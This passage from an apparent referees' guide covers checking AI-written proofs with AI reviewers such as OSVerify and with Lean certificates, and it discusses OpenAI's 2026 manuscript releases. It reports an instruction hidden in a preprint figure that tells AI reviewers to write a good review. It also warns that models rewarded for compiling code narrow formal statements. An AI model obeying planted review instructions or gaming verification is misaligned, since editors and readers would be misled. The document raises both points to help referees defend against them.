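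| Judge | Reported difference from the experts' average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.36 in combinatorics |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | +0.30 in combinatorics |
| DeepSeek-V3 | up to +0.20, but −0.14 in complex analysis |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | up to +0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 in algorithms |
| Grok 4 | −0.15 in complex analysis, −0.07 in algorithms |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | closest to the experts across the widest range of fields |

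The generosity in combinatorics should concern anyone refereeing a classification, because many classifications are combinatorial arguments about finite structures.

The judges missed some errors of the kind that ruin a completeness proof. One problem was to show that every cut in a graph (the set of edges between two groups of points) is a disjoint union of minimal cuts. The graph may be infinite, but GPT-5 Pro's proof assumed that it was finite so that an induction would end. A human expert objected that this lost generality. GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro all gave the proof full marks, and GPT-5.2 Pro listed the finite graph among the things the proof had set up correctly.

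Another proof used circular reasoning to show that a certain map leaves every fraction unchanged. The expert gave the proof half marks, but all seven judges gave it full marks. Five of the judges also gave scores between 0.5 and 0.75 to a text that restated the theorem and broke off in the first sentence of the proof.

The test was hard for the judges in one respect, because they had to give a score before explaining it and did not have to name an error. More detailed marking instructions hardly changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts (the correlation was 0.69 under one rubric and 0.67 under the other). GPT-5.2 Pro also drafted the rubrics, which the experts then revised, so its results may be slightly inflated. The models predate the current generation, and newer ones may miss fewer errors.

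OSVerify did better than single judges and voting in its developers' tests. The next table gives the percentage of flawed proofs that each design rejected with gpt-oss-120b when allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones. Hard2Verify is a set of AI-written solutions to difficult contest problems.

| Design | Putnam contest | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
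| 16 votes | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A zero means that the single judge raised too many false alarms, so the only permitted option was to accept every proof. Nie and colleagues chose weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the reviewer to solve. Even so, the best result on research problems leaves about 38% of flawed proofs undetected. If half of all manuscripts were correct, a pass from this reviewer would raise the probability that a manuscript is correct from 50% to only about 72%.

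### Why a model may pass its own argument

A model draws on the same training when it writes a proof and when it judges one. If it has learned a false version of a theorem, such as one that omits a condition, it may use that version in a proof and then accept it when reviewing. Asking the model to reread the proof doesn't supply the missing condition.

The same weakness remains when a harness revises a draft until its own reviewer accepts it. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 flawed proofs. A second reviewer with the same success rate but unrelated weaknesses would catch 24 of the remaining 40. A second run of the first reviewer might catch hardly any.

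Different models can also share a weakness, since they are trained on much of the same material. The seven judges that accepted the circular argument came from seven model families.

### Reviews of research manuscripts

A recent proof of the Manin constant conjecture shows that repeated approval by reviewers can be weak evidence that a proof is correct. An elliptic curve is a curve with an equation such as y² = x³ − x. Certain elliptic curves with rational coefficients are called optimal. Each optimal curve has a Manin constant, a whole number that compares two natural scales of measurement on the curve. The conjecture is that this number is always 1 or −1.

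In *On The Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) present a proof they obtained with AI systems and describe how they checked it. In the first attempt, the agents claimed to have solved the conjecture, but the human authors found that the agents had proved only that the constant divides the degree of a certain map. If the degree is 6, for instance, the constant could still be 2, 3 or 6.

Later agents, running on Codex 6-Astra, produced a draft of the full proof. Zhuoni Chi ran twelve independent checks of it with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex 6-Astra, the model that had written it. Every check passed, although the draft contained an error. If each check had independently had a 38% chance of missing an error, as GPT-5.2 Pro did in the comparison with experts, all twelve would miss it only about once in 110,000 cases. The checks therefore probably shared a weakness, or the error was unusually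 hard to see.

Shurui Liu found a false claim in the draft by running OSVerify on GPT-5.6 Sol. The draft said that a certain power series has rational coefficients for *every* elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, which include all the rational numbers (fractions) and many others. Such a curve can itself have coefficients that are not rational, so there is no reason to expect its series to have only rational ones. The false claim affected three places, and OSVerify suggested a fix for them. A second run, on the newer GPT-6 Astra, found nothing more.

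This case doesn't show that OSVerify found the error because of its two-stage design. The twelve checks used other models, and a plain reading by GPT-5.6 Sol might have found the error too.

In his notes, Liu describes another manuscript, an AI-assisted proof that two bases in representation theory coincide. OSVerify found a major error, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it. A referee should therefore recheck the whole of a repaired proof, not just the passage that changed.

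OSVerify also reported a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems in their fields. Nie and colleagues write that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked these mistakes, that human experts confirmed them, and that the main conclusions remained valid after revision. A confirmed mistake is therefore a reason to ask for a correction, but the referee still has to work out whether the theorem holds.

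People connected with the tool reported these successes. Liu is an author of the Manin proof, the OSVerify paper and the notes. The accounts of the eleven preprints also focus on confirmed mistakes. A tool that reported fifty errors per paper, one of them real, could produce the same list of successes, and experts would have to discard the other forty-nine.

A single model can also find a serious gap. *Invariant Primes in Lubin-Tate Space and Hovey-Strickland at Every Height* (2026), a paper that doesn't involve OSVerify, has a statement on AI use that credits ChatGPT with finding a problem where the proof passed from an infinite set of coordinates to finite approximations. ChatGPT also suggested the repair, which the author then checked and rewrote.

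### False alarms

False alarms waste a referee's time, and a referee who trusts one may reject a correct theorem. Gonzalez and colleagues compared seven judges and found that DeepSeek-V3 had the highest false-alarm rate, at 12.3%. They suggest that marks in complex analysis were low because the judges penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that experts were happy to leave out.

The 5% limit in the table of OSVerify's results is a favourable case, because the developers chose each threshold using the same proofs they then measured performance on. In a more realistic test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid contest solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones (4%), but with so few solutions the true rejection rate for valid solutions could be as high as about 14%.

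All 50 valid solutions in the test were official ones from the contest's archive, while AI models wrote the flawed ones. The result therefore doesn't show how often OSVerify rejects correct AI-written proofs, and differences in style may have made the two groups easier to separate. Hard2Verify avoids this problem because models wrote all its solutions, but only 37 of them are valid.

The study of Euclid's *Elements* includes a false alarm about a missing case. Li and colleagues told their AI judge to presume that a proof was valid and to report an error only if it could complete a written justification. Experts still overturned three of the 29 reports, all concerning Propositions 9 and 10 of Book IX.

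These propositions are about sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, …, in which each term is a fixed multiple of the previous one. Proposition 9 states that if the second term is a square, all later terms are squares. The models were given statements that mentioned only squares, and their proofs established those statements. But the judge also had Euclid's proofs in Thomas Heath's translation, which also cover cubes, as in 1, 8, 64, 512, …, and it concluded that the AI-written proofs had left out the cube case.

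The experts, who are co-authors of the study, were right about the statements the models received. But Heath's full statements of both propositions have a second part about cubes, so the data set probably contained shortened versions. The judge and the experts were in effect checking different theorems. Before asking an author to supply a missing case, a referee should confirm that the theorem covers it.

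The judge's own reading produced 18 reports, of which 15 were correct. The other 11 reports came from the geometric audit. The judge therefore caught at most 15 of the 26 confirmed errors, or 58%. The experts looked at only 18 of the proofs that had passed, so there may be other errors that neither the judge nor the audit found.

### Working with an AI reviewer

Asking an AI reviewer for a specific false step is better than asking whether the proof is correct, because a model can answer the second question without identifying anything the referee can check. The model should quote the sentence, state the exact claim it disputes, give the smallest counterexample it can find, and explain which part of the theorem depends on the claim. The referee can then check the counterexample by hand, as with the divided square, without trusting the model.

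Some errors have no counterexample, because the disputed claim is true but the author hasn't proved it. In that case the reviewer should state the missing lemma in full, with all its quantifiers. The referee can then judge whether an expert could prove it in a few lines.

The referee should give each reported error, along with the theorem and the complete proof, to a fresh session, preferably with a different model, and ask whether the error is real and whether it damages the result or only the wording. The answer helps the referee decide which reports to read first, but the referee makes the final decision.

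It also helps to ask the author which models wrote and checked the manuscript, and to use at least one other model in the review. Two models from different companies are likely to differ more than two runs of the same model. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than agreement between two experts who have worked through the proof separately.

If an AI reviewer reports no errors, a referee should never count that as confirmation of the proof. To get some idea of how well the reviewer detects errors, the referee can plant one in a copy of the manuscript. For a classification, this could mean deleting one case, or removing "connected" from a lemma that needs it. If the reviewer misses the planted error, its failure to find errors in the original is very little evidence that the proof is correct. If it finds the planted error, that is only mildly reassuring, because a planted error may be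 easier to see than a natural one.

A human needs to check completeness and uniform bounds even when the AI reviewers have found no errors. OSVerify instructs the proposer to look for an answer that "proves only examples, one direction, or a non-exhaustive subset" of a classification. But the proposer reports such an omission only when it examines the whole proof, because a missing case may not make any sentence in the individual parts wrong. Similarly, a constant can be correct where the author introduces it and wrong only when it reappears pages later with a different object.

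Without help from the AI reviewer, the referee should list the cases and what each constant depends on. The AI can then challenge specific entries, for example by searching for an object that fits none of the cases, or for a sequence of objects that forces a supposedly fixed constant to grow.

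## Using formal proof checkers

Lean's kernel checks each inference in a proof against fixed rules, whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, whereas an AI reviewer gives an opinion. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. An unreliable author can therefore produce a reliable formal proof.

The kernel certifies the formal statement, which may not be the theorem stated in the paper's abstract. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns about several ways the two can differ. An author can define and name the statement that 2 + 2 = 5 without proving it, or give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to a statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis. An author can also redefine the natural numbers so that an unrelated theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

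### A classification claim in Lean

In simplified Lean, a classification claim consists of three theorems:

```
completeness : ∀ x, P x → ∃ y ∈ L, x ≈ y
realisation  : ∀ y ∈ L, P y
no_repeats   : ∀ y ∈ L, ∀ z ∈ L, y ≈ z → y = z
```

The first line means that for every x with property P, some y on the list L is equivalent to x. In Euclid's theorem, x ranges over the convex polyhedra, P means "regular", L contains the five solids and ≈ means "similar". The kernel checks the three theorems using the definitions the author supplies, so all three can compile and still be much weaker than Euclid's theorem.

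A property that nothing has is the most extreme case. Take the calculation with p and q from the first section, and suppose an author writes

```
∀ p q : ℕ, 3 ≤ p → 3 ≤ q → 1/p + 1/q > 1/2 → (p, q) ∈ L
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/p, 1/q and 1/2 are all 0. The condition becomes 0 + 0 > 0, which no pair satisfies, and the theorem compiles for any list L, even an empty one. The author should have converted p and q to fractions first. An attempt to prove realisation would have exposed the mistake, because the pair (3,3) fails the condition too.

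Proving realisation does not rule out a P that is merely too strict. Suppose the author stores each vertex of a polyhedron as three fractions, because computers can handle fractions exactly. The squared distance between two such points is always a fraction. In a regular pentagon, the squared diagonal is φ² times the squared side, and φ² is irrational, so the vertices of a regular pentagon cannot all have fractional coordinates. This definition therefore excludes the dodecahedron, which has pentagonal faces, and the icosahedron, in which the five neighbours of each vertex form a regular pentagon. All three theorems compile with a list of only three solids.

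An equivalence that is too coarse also shortens the list. If ≈ means "has the same number of edges", three entries are again enough, because the cube also covers the octahedron (12 edges each) and the dodecahedron covers the icosahedron (30 each). The referee can detect this by asking for a proof that anything equivalent to a regular solid is itself regular. No such proof exists here, because a hexagonal pyramid also has 12 edges but isn't regular.

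A reviewer can miss a bound on a variable in a formal statement. For example, Lean accepts a proof that, for 1 < n < 300, n divides 2ⁿ − 2 exactly when n is prime. Without the upper bound, the claim is false, because 341 divides 2³⁴¹ − 2 but is not prime. The bound is harder to notice if the author declares n to be of type `Fin 300`, Lean's name for the numbers from 0 to 299.

Finally, the author can assume the difficult part. The command `axiom` adds any statement to the system, including a false one, and `sorry` skips a proof. Both leave a trace, because the command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem relies on beyond the rules of logic. But an author can also write

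```
theorem completeness (h : KeyLemma) : ∀ x, P x → ∃ y ∈ L, x ≈ y
```

A proof that takes KeyLemma as a hypothesis is a complete proof of "if KeyLemma holds, then the list is complete", so `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual. A definition can also contain an unproved assumption. For example, if the file defines a polyhedron as an object that satisfies V − E + F = 2, nobody has to prove Euler's formula, and the theorem doesn't cover any object that violates it.

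### Which errors block a formal proof

Lean requires a proof that a split into cases covers everything. The earlier split of functions into "always positive", "always zero" and "always negative" misses f(x) = x, so no such proof exists and the author can't complete the file.

Lean also enforces the order of quantifiers. The two earlier statements about the faces of convex polyhedra become:

```
∀ x, ∃ C, faces x ≤ C
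∃ C, ∀ x, faces x ≤ C
```

The author can prove the first statement by choosing C to be `faces x`. In the second, the author has to supply C before introducing x, so the same choice makes Lean report x as an unknown name. The error appears exactly where a human reader might overlook that the constant depends on the object.

| Fault in the prose | Result in Lean |
|---|---|
| A case is missing | The proof stays incomplete |
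| The constant depends on the object | The proof of the uniform bound fails |
| A theorem doesn't apply to the objects in question | The proof of its hypotheses fails |
| A cited theorem doesn't exist | The author has to prove it or openly assume it |
| Local constructions disagree where they overlap | The proof of agreement fails |
| The formal theorem covers fewer objects than the abstract | The file compiles |
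| The formal theorem has its quantifiers in the wrong order | The file compiles |

Someone stuck on a missing case can either prove it or narrow the formal statement to exclude it. Rewarding a model only for code that compiles encourages it to narrow the statement. The referee should therefore ask who wrote the formal statement and whether it existed before the proof.

Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, helps to separate checking the statement from checking the proof. A trusted person writes the statement in a file called Challenge, and the prover puts the proof in a file called Solution. Comparator then checks that the solution proves the same statement, uses only the permitted axioms and is accepted by Lean's kernel. The referee still has to read the Challenge file and its definitions, but can leave the proof to the software.

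### The forced Navier–Stokes certificate

Even a correct formal theorem doesn't show that the prose proof accompanying it is correct. The best-documented example is OpenAI's result of 8 September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI announced that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop infinite values in finite time if a suitable outside force acts on it. The result doesn't show whether this can happen without an outside force. Port reports in *Matemaatikuid tabanud vapustused sarnanevad ärkava Vesuuviga* that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and that putting the result into Lean took another 17 hours. According to Liu, the Lean code is about 230,000 lines long.

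Liu also writes that critics disputed whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but the paper he cites makes a narrower objection. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but object that it uses a partly different argument and so doesn't certify the written proof. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

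Their first example is an estimate for the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both arguments write the input as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Each derivative of the input adds a factor of about 1/(1 + |k|), and solving the equation removes one such factor. The result is a sum of terms 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the paper and of terms of order 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ in the Lean code. Both sums are finite, because the sum over pairs of whole numbers is finite whenever the exponent is above 2. The paper's stronger estimate therefore looks right, but only this calculation supports it, because Lean checked the weaker one.

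The second example is a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's version depends on one measure of the flow and holds for almost every time. The Lean version also depends on a second measure but holds for every time. Neither bound obviously implies the other. Part of the paper's argument cites a published theorem that the Lean proof doesn't use, so a referee can't use the certificate to check whether the paper applied that theorem correctly.

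Bastounis and colleagues reproduced the effect with the simple claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. They asked the model to turn this proof into Lean code that compiles, and it returned a correct proof with the correct factors. A reader who saw only that "the proof compiles in Lean" would have trusted the false proof.

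The Lean proof is likely to depart from the manuscript's argument, because the model revises its code until the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, and the kernel doesn't check whether that proof follows the manuscript. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve this, since someone would still have to compare the translation with the manuscript.

A certificate for the main theorem can settle whether the theorem is true, but a journal that prints the prose proof still needs a referee to check it. This check matters most for intermediate results. For example, an author who later cites the pressure bound from OpenAI's paper can't rely on the Lean certificate for that exact inequality.

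### Certificates announced in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI's release of 6 October included Lean versions of many proofs, but not of every manuscript, according to the Free Press Journal. Liu reports that about half of the 722 manuscripts had no verification at release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted that the independent mathematicians whom OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings. Because coverage can be partial, a referee can't rely on a general statement that a collection "includes Lean proofs" and has to look for the certificate of the particular theorem.

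thezvi (2026) pointed out in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew all came from the group without Lean proofs. All three had the same sign error, so they count as one example.

Two much larger files followed on 20 November. The table gives their status in that month, with the September result for comparison.

| Result | Lines of Lean | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | about 230,000 | critics accept the theorem but dispute the match with the written proof |
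| Navier–Stokes without a force | about 600,000 | no independent check yet, and the numerical part is unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis | about 17 million | the Lean and Mathlib communities have certified the statement and the proof |

The middle result, by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, is a stronger claim than OpenAI's because the flow has to break down without any outside force. Liu's account shows that the number of lines means little, because nobody can judge the whole proof until its authors release the numerical part.

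### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a completeness claim. It concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex numbers s. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal version. Slightly rearranged, it is:

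```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1/2
```

The condition s ≠ 1 doesn't appear in the usual prose statement. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The extra condition excludes only this artificial value. A referee should find a similar reason for every difference between the formal and prose statements.

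Loeffler and Stoll described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), a year before Alpöge announced his proof, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. Mathlib's maintainers had also checked the statement. The certificate is therefore far stronger than one in which the same model writes both the statement and the proof.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared both the statement and the proof correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the communities had used several proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, because Lean source files can contain code that interferes with the computer that compiles them.

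Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Another checker reached its step limit on five files, which passed once he raised the limit. Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether it yields other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is a good way to expose a faulty definition. Some full replays of the proof were still running on 22 November, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

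The certificate also covers a generalised Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explained that this version applies to Dirichlet L-functions, a large family of functions related to the zeta function, but not to the wider families that some versions of the conjecture include. An author who cites the certificate for one of those wider families would be overclaiming.

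The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. Rubinstein has published a draft explanation, but any such account is a new prose proof, and as with Navier–Stokes, the Lean files don't certify its individual steps.

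### Asking for a formal proof

In Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025), an online exchange among Lean users, Emily Riehl defended a proposal to require formal proofs for AI-generated mathematical text. She acknowledged that this is a higher standard than the one for human authors. She justified the difference by arguing that human proofs tend to be more reliable than they look on the page, because experts can often supply what is missing and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake.

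Timothy Chow agreed that there was a problem, but worried that many authors would hide their use of AI if admitting it meant months of extra work and hiding it had no penalty. He made this argument in November 2025, when formalising a paper was slow work for people. The 17 hours for Navier–Stokes suggest that AI companies can now do it quickly, although an individual author may not have comparable resources.

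In the same discussion, Terence Tao suggested a compromise in which an author formalises the most intricate part of a paper, taking as axioms certain preparatory lemmas that the paper justifies in the ordinary way. For a classification, the referee could ask for a formal proof of the reduction to cases and of the search through them, with published theorems as explicit assumptions. Lean would then rule out a missing case within the formal statement. The referee would still check the assumptions against their sources.

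### Checking a certificate

The referee, or a colleague who knows Lean, should begin by building the whole project on an isolated machine. The Lean community asks authors for a complete repository because Lean and Mathlib change so often that a single file may not compile elsewhere. The reviewer should also confirm that the build includes the file with the main theorem, since a project can compile without errors only because that file was left out.

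The next step is to run `#print axioms` followed by the name of the main theorem. The output should list only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second allows a choice from any non-empty collection, and the third lets Lean treat equivalent objects as equal. If `sorryAx` appears, a proof is missing somewhere. Any other name is an assumption the author added, which the manuscript should justify.

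After that, the referee should read the theorem itself, including every hypothesis before the colon, and trace each definition back to Mathlib. This can be quick even when the proof is enormous. The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines to state, and the other 17 million or so lines do not affect its meaning.

Testing a definition is more reliable than reading it. The referee can ask the author for short Lean proofs that familiar objects satisfy it and that near misses don't. The next table lists such tests for the claim that there are exactly five regular convex polyhedra up to similarity.

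| Words in the theorem | What to find in Lean | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| "convex polyhedra" | the range of x | the dodecahedron and a hexagonal prism are both in it |
| "regular" | P | a cube has the property, and a 1 × 1 × 2 brick doesn't |
| "up to similarity" | ≈ | a cube is equivalent to an enlarged cube but not to an octahedron |
| "exactly five" | L and all three theorems | L has five entries |

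The first test catches the file that stores vertices as fractions, because the author can't construct the dodecahedron in it. The third test catches the equivalence based on edges. For a new classification, the referee should choose the objects without consulting the author and include the extreme cases from the completeness check.

The last step is to compare the formal theorem with the prose one. Every word in the prose that restricts or extends the claim needs a counterpart in the code, and every condition in the code needs one in the prose. People usually have to make this comparison themselves, because Mathlib contains vetted statements of only a few famous theorems and conjectures. For any theorem that isn't stated there, the Lean community considers confirmation by a Lean expert a necessary part of verification. The referee and the expert should go through the definitions together,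 since the referee may know little about Lean and the expert may know little about the paper's subject.

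## Verdict, report and correction

After these checks, a referee must give the editor one recommendation based on faults that differ greatly in seriousness. First Proof's referees faced this problem in June, and some asked how to tell one grade from the next. Abouzaid and colleagues gave them the rule mentioned earlier: a mathematical error or gap calls for minor revisions if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to repair it without another review, and major revisions if somebody would have to check the repair.

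The rule depends on the referee's confidence, not on the length of the repair. Adding ten pages of routine calculation can be a minor revision, while adding one missing line can be a major one if nobody is sure that the line is true. The rule doesn't separate major revisions from rejections, so the referees also had to decide whether the strategy was clearly salvageable.

The rule also assumes that a competent person will make the repair. Someone who submits an AI-written manuscript may not understand the argument and may ask a model to fix the fault. Liu's notes, mentioned earlier, describe a proof that still contained a fatal error after GPT-6 Pro had repaired it. If the referee doesn't know whether the author can make the repair, the safe choices are to write the repair into the report or to ask to see the new version.

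### Applying the rule

A missing case is minor if its proof is routine and the list stays the same. The tiling proof that overlooked the brick-wall arrangement needed only two more lines. If the missing case adds an object to the list, the theorem was false as stated. The referee should then read the new version, because a different list is a new claim with two halves to prove. If the missing case contains the main difficulty, as in the Momus harness's answer to June's problem 6, too little has been proved for there to be a proof to revise.

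If a constant is not uniform, the verdict depends on how much uniformity the theorem requires. In the earlier example with xⁿ, the choice n = 459 works for every x up to 0.99. An author who needs only that range can add the restriction, which is a minor revision. In Guth's problem about boxes, finding one constant for all boxes is the whole difficulty. A proof that lets the constant depend on the box does not address that difficulty, so the referee should reject it.

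A referee who finds a false lemma should check how the proof uses it. One referee of ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 found the strategy overview misleading at best and perhaps simply false, but still rated the solution essentially flawless because the overview played no technical role. A false lemma that the proof uses is a minor fault if the referee can state a true version strong enough for the proof. The false lemma in the UCLA harness's answer to problem 3 had no such replacement. It supported almost the whole range up to 1/3, and all three referees recommended rejection.

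A step that a referee fails to follow may not be a gap. In the UCLA solution to problem 2, one referee flagged a step as unclear, but it followed immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks.

### The split over submission 8A

The rule didn't help with submission 8A, ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8. The missing proof of its central fact was clearly not a minor fault, and the referees debated whether to recommend major revisions or rejection. The editors chose rejection, but their summary doesn't record why.

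Two other verdicts suggest the decision was close. Both referees of the UCLA solution to the same problem recommended major revisions despite its gaps, because an expert could potentially turn its ideas into a complete proof with substantial effort. ChatGPT's solution to problem 10 lacked its main technical result, but all three referees recommended major revisions, one of them because the rest of the strategy seemed coherent.

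In problem 10, a referee had confirmed that the approach works. In 8A, the referees thought only that the missing fact was probably true, so they could not be sure that the strategy would succeed. This difference would justify the two verdicts, although it may not be the reason for them. In either case, a journal author needs a precise statement of the missing fact.

### Writing the report

For each serious fault, the referee should quote the sentence, give its page, and state whether it is false or only unproved. If it is false, the referee should give a counterexample that satisfies every hypothesis. If it is unproved, the referee should write out the missing statement in full, including everything its constants may depend on.

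The author also needs to know which parts of the proof are still valid. In their summary of the UCLA answer to problem 3, for example, the editors credited the submission with the values of p it had handled correctly, despite its false lemma. A referee can go further and state the strongest theorem that the existing argument proves, so that the author can see how far it falls short of the abstract's claim.

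The report should list any parts that were too hard to check. The UCLA solution to problem 6 passed as essentially flawless, but one referee warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that checking them line by line was quite difficult. An editor who knows this can look for a second reader.

The referee should also disclose any use of an AI reviewer and confirm its findings independently, because authors can manipulate such systems. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an instruction hidden in a figure of a biomechanics preprint, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The hidden text told any AI system reading the paper to write a "balanced but ultimately good review". The publisher has retracted the published paper.

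### An invented specimen

The manuscript and the report in this example are invented. The manuscript has one theorem:

*A positive whole number n equals a² − b², for whole numbers a > b ≥ 0, if and only if n is odd. There is a constant C such that no n has more than C such representations.*

The proof has three steps:

1. If n = 2m + 1, then n = (m + 1)² − m².
2. If n = a² − b², divide a and b by any common factor. One of them is then even and the other odd, so n is odd.
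3. Since n = (a − b)(a + b), the number a − b lies between 1 and n, and it determines a and b. So n has at most n representations. Let C be the largest of these bounds.

A referee could write:

> **Invented referee report**
>
> I recommend major revisions, because both sentences of the theorem are false. Step 1 is correct. In Step 2, the claim "One of them is then even and the other odd" fails for a = 3 and b = 1, which have no common factor and give n = 8. Dividing by a common factor also changes n, turning 12 = 4² − 2² into 3 = 2² − 1², so an odd result does not show that the original number was odd. Both 8 and 12 are counterexamples to the "only if" half of the theorem. Step 3 correctly gives a bound for each n, but these bounds have no maximum. No constant C exists, because 9ᵏ has k + 1 representations for every k, given by the products 3ⁱ × 3²ᵏ⁻ⁱ with i from 0 to k. The author should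 delete this claim. The argument does prove that every odd positive whole number is a difference of two squares and that every positive whole number n has at most n such representations. It can be extended to a full classification. If a and b are both even or both odd, then a − b and a + b are both even, so 4 divides n. Conversely, 4m = (m + 1)² − (m − 1)². The correct list therefore consists of the odd numbers and the multiples of 4. A referee should see the revised manuscript, because the main theorem and the abstract will both change.

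The surviving theorem is not a classification. It keeps the realisation half, that every odd number works, and loses the completeness half. The referee found a short repair for that half and could defend a verdict of minor revisions, since nobody needs to review two lines that are already in the report. The stricter verdict is safer when the author may ask a model to rewrite the whole paper. (A real referee would also point out that the correct classification is well known.)

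### OpenAI's October manuscripts

A journal normally settles these questions before it publishes a paper. Much of the checking of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 began after their release. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the company described them as raw research data, not polished papers.

According to Fakti.bg, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about 50% of the results had no full verification. Infobae, citing the repository, reported that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, leaving 58% without one. Neither outlet explained the difference.

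The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of the sign error mentioned earlier, which had spread from one of them to the two that depended on it. A referee of either dependent manuscript might have found nothing wrong in its own reasoning, because the error was in the result it imported. When one manuscript fails, readers therefore have to recheck every other manuscript that uses it. A theorem can still survive a failed proof if somebody finds another construction.

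Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg reported that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, relaying Scientific American, credited outside experts. The difference matters because an internal audit can cover the whole batch, whereas outside experts read what interests them.

OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts. It listed "corrected statements" among the changes, which means that some original claims were wrong as written. Infobae cited a harsher account in The Conversation, according to which errors invalidated the conclusions of some of the corrected papers. Infobae, Mint and Fakti.bg describe the corrections by type but don't name the seventeen manuscripts, so readers can't tell from their reports whether any of the manuscripts claimed a classification.

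The seventeen manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is not an error rate, because nobody could have refereed more than a small part of the collection in one day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to emerge. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the part of the release without Lean proofs.

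Townsend also thought that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, Infobae reported. OpenAI's Dan Roberts said the company would keep adding formal proofs and any corrections it found. Fakti.bg reported that OpenAI would withdraw whatever it could not fix. Infobae's account of 29 November mentions no further withdrawals.

### A reversed condition in an August proof

OpenAI had prepared an earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with more human help. It presents ten results, each of which resolves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one. According to the company's description, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts together with the model that had found the arguments, and the model then formalised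 the results.

Even so, the audit by Sienicki and Sienicki found a reversed condition in one of the proofs and included a repair. As with the Navier–Stokes result, a formal proof of the theorem doesn't rule out this kind of error in the written proof.

A reversed condition may be a slip of wording or an error in the argument, depending on which version the later steps use. Suppose a proof needs a whole number N above 1/δ, but the author writes "below 1/δ". If every later step uses N > 1/δ, the author only has to correct one word, but if a later estimate uses N < 1/δ, that estimate and everything built on it need a new proof. A referee should trace the condition through the manuscript before choosing between minor and major revisions. Publishing the repair also lets other readers check it instead of devising their own.

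### What the advisory group recommends

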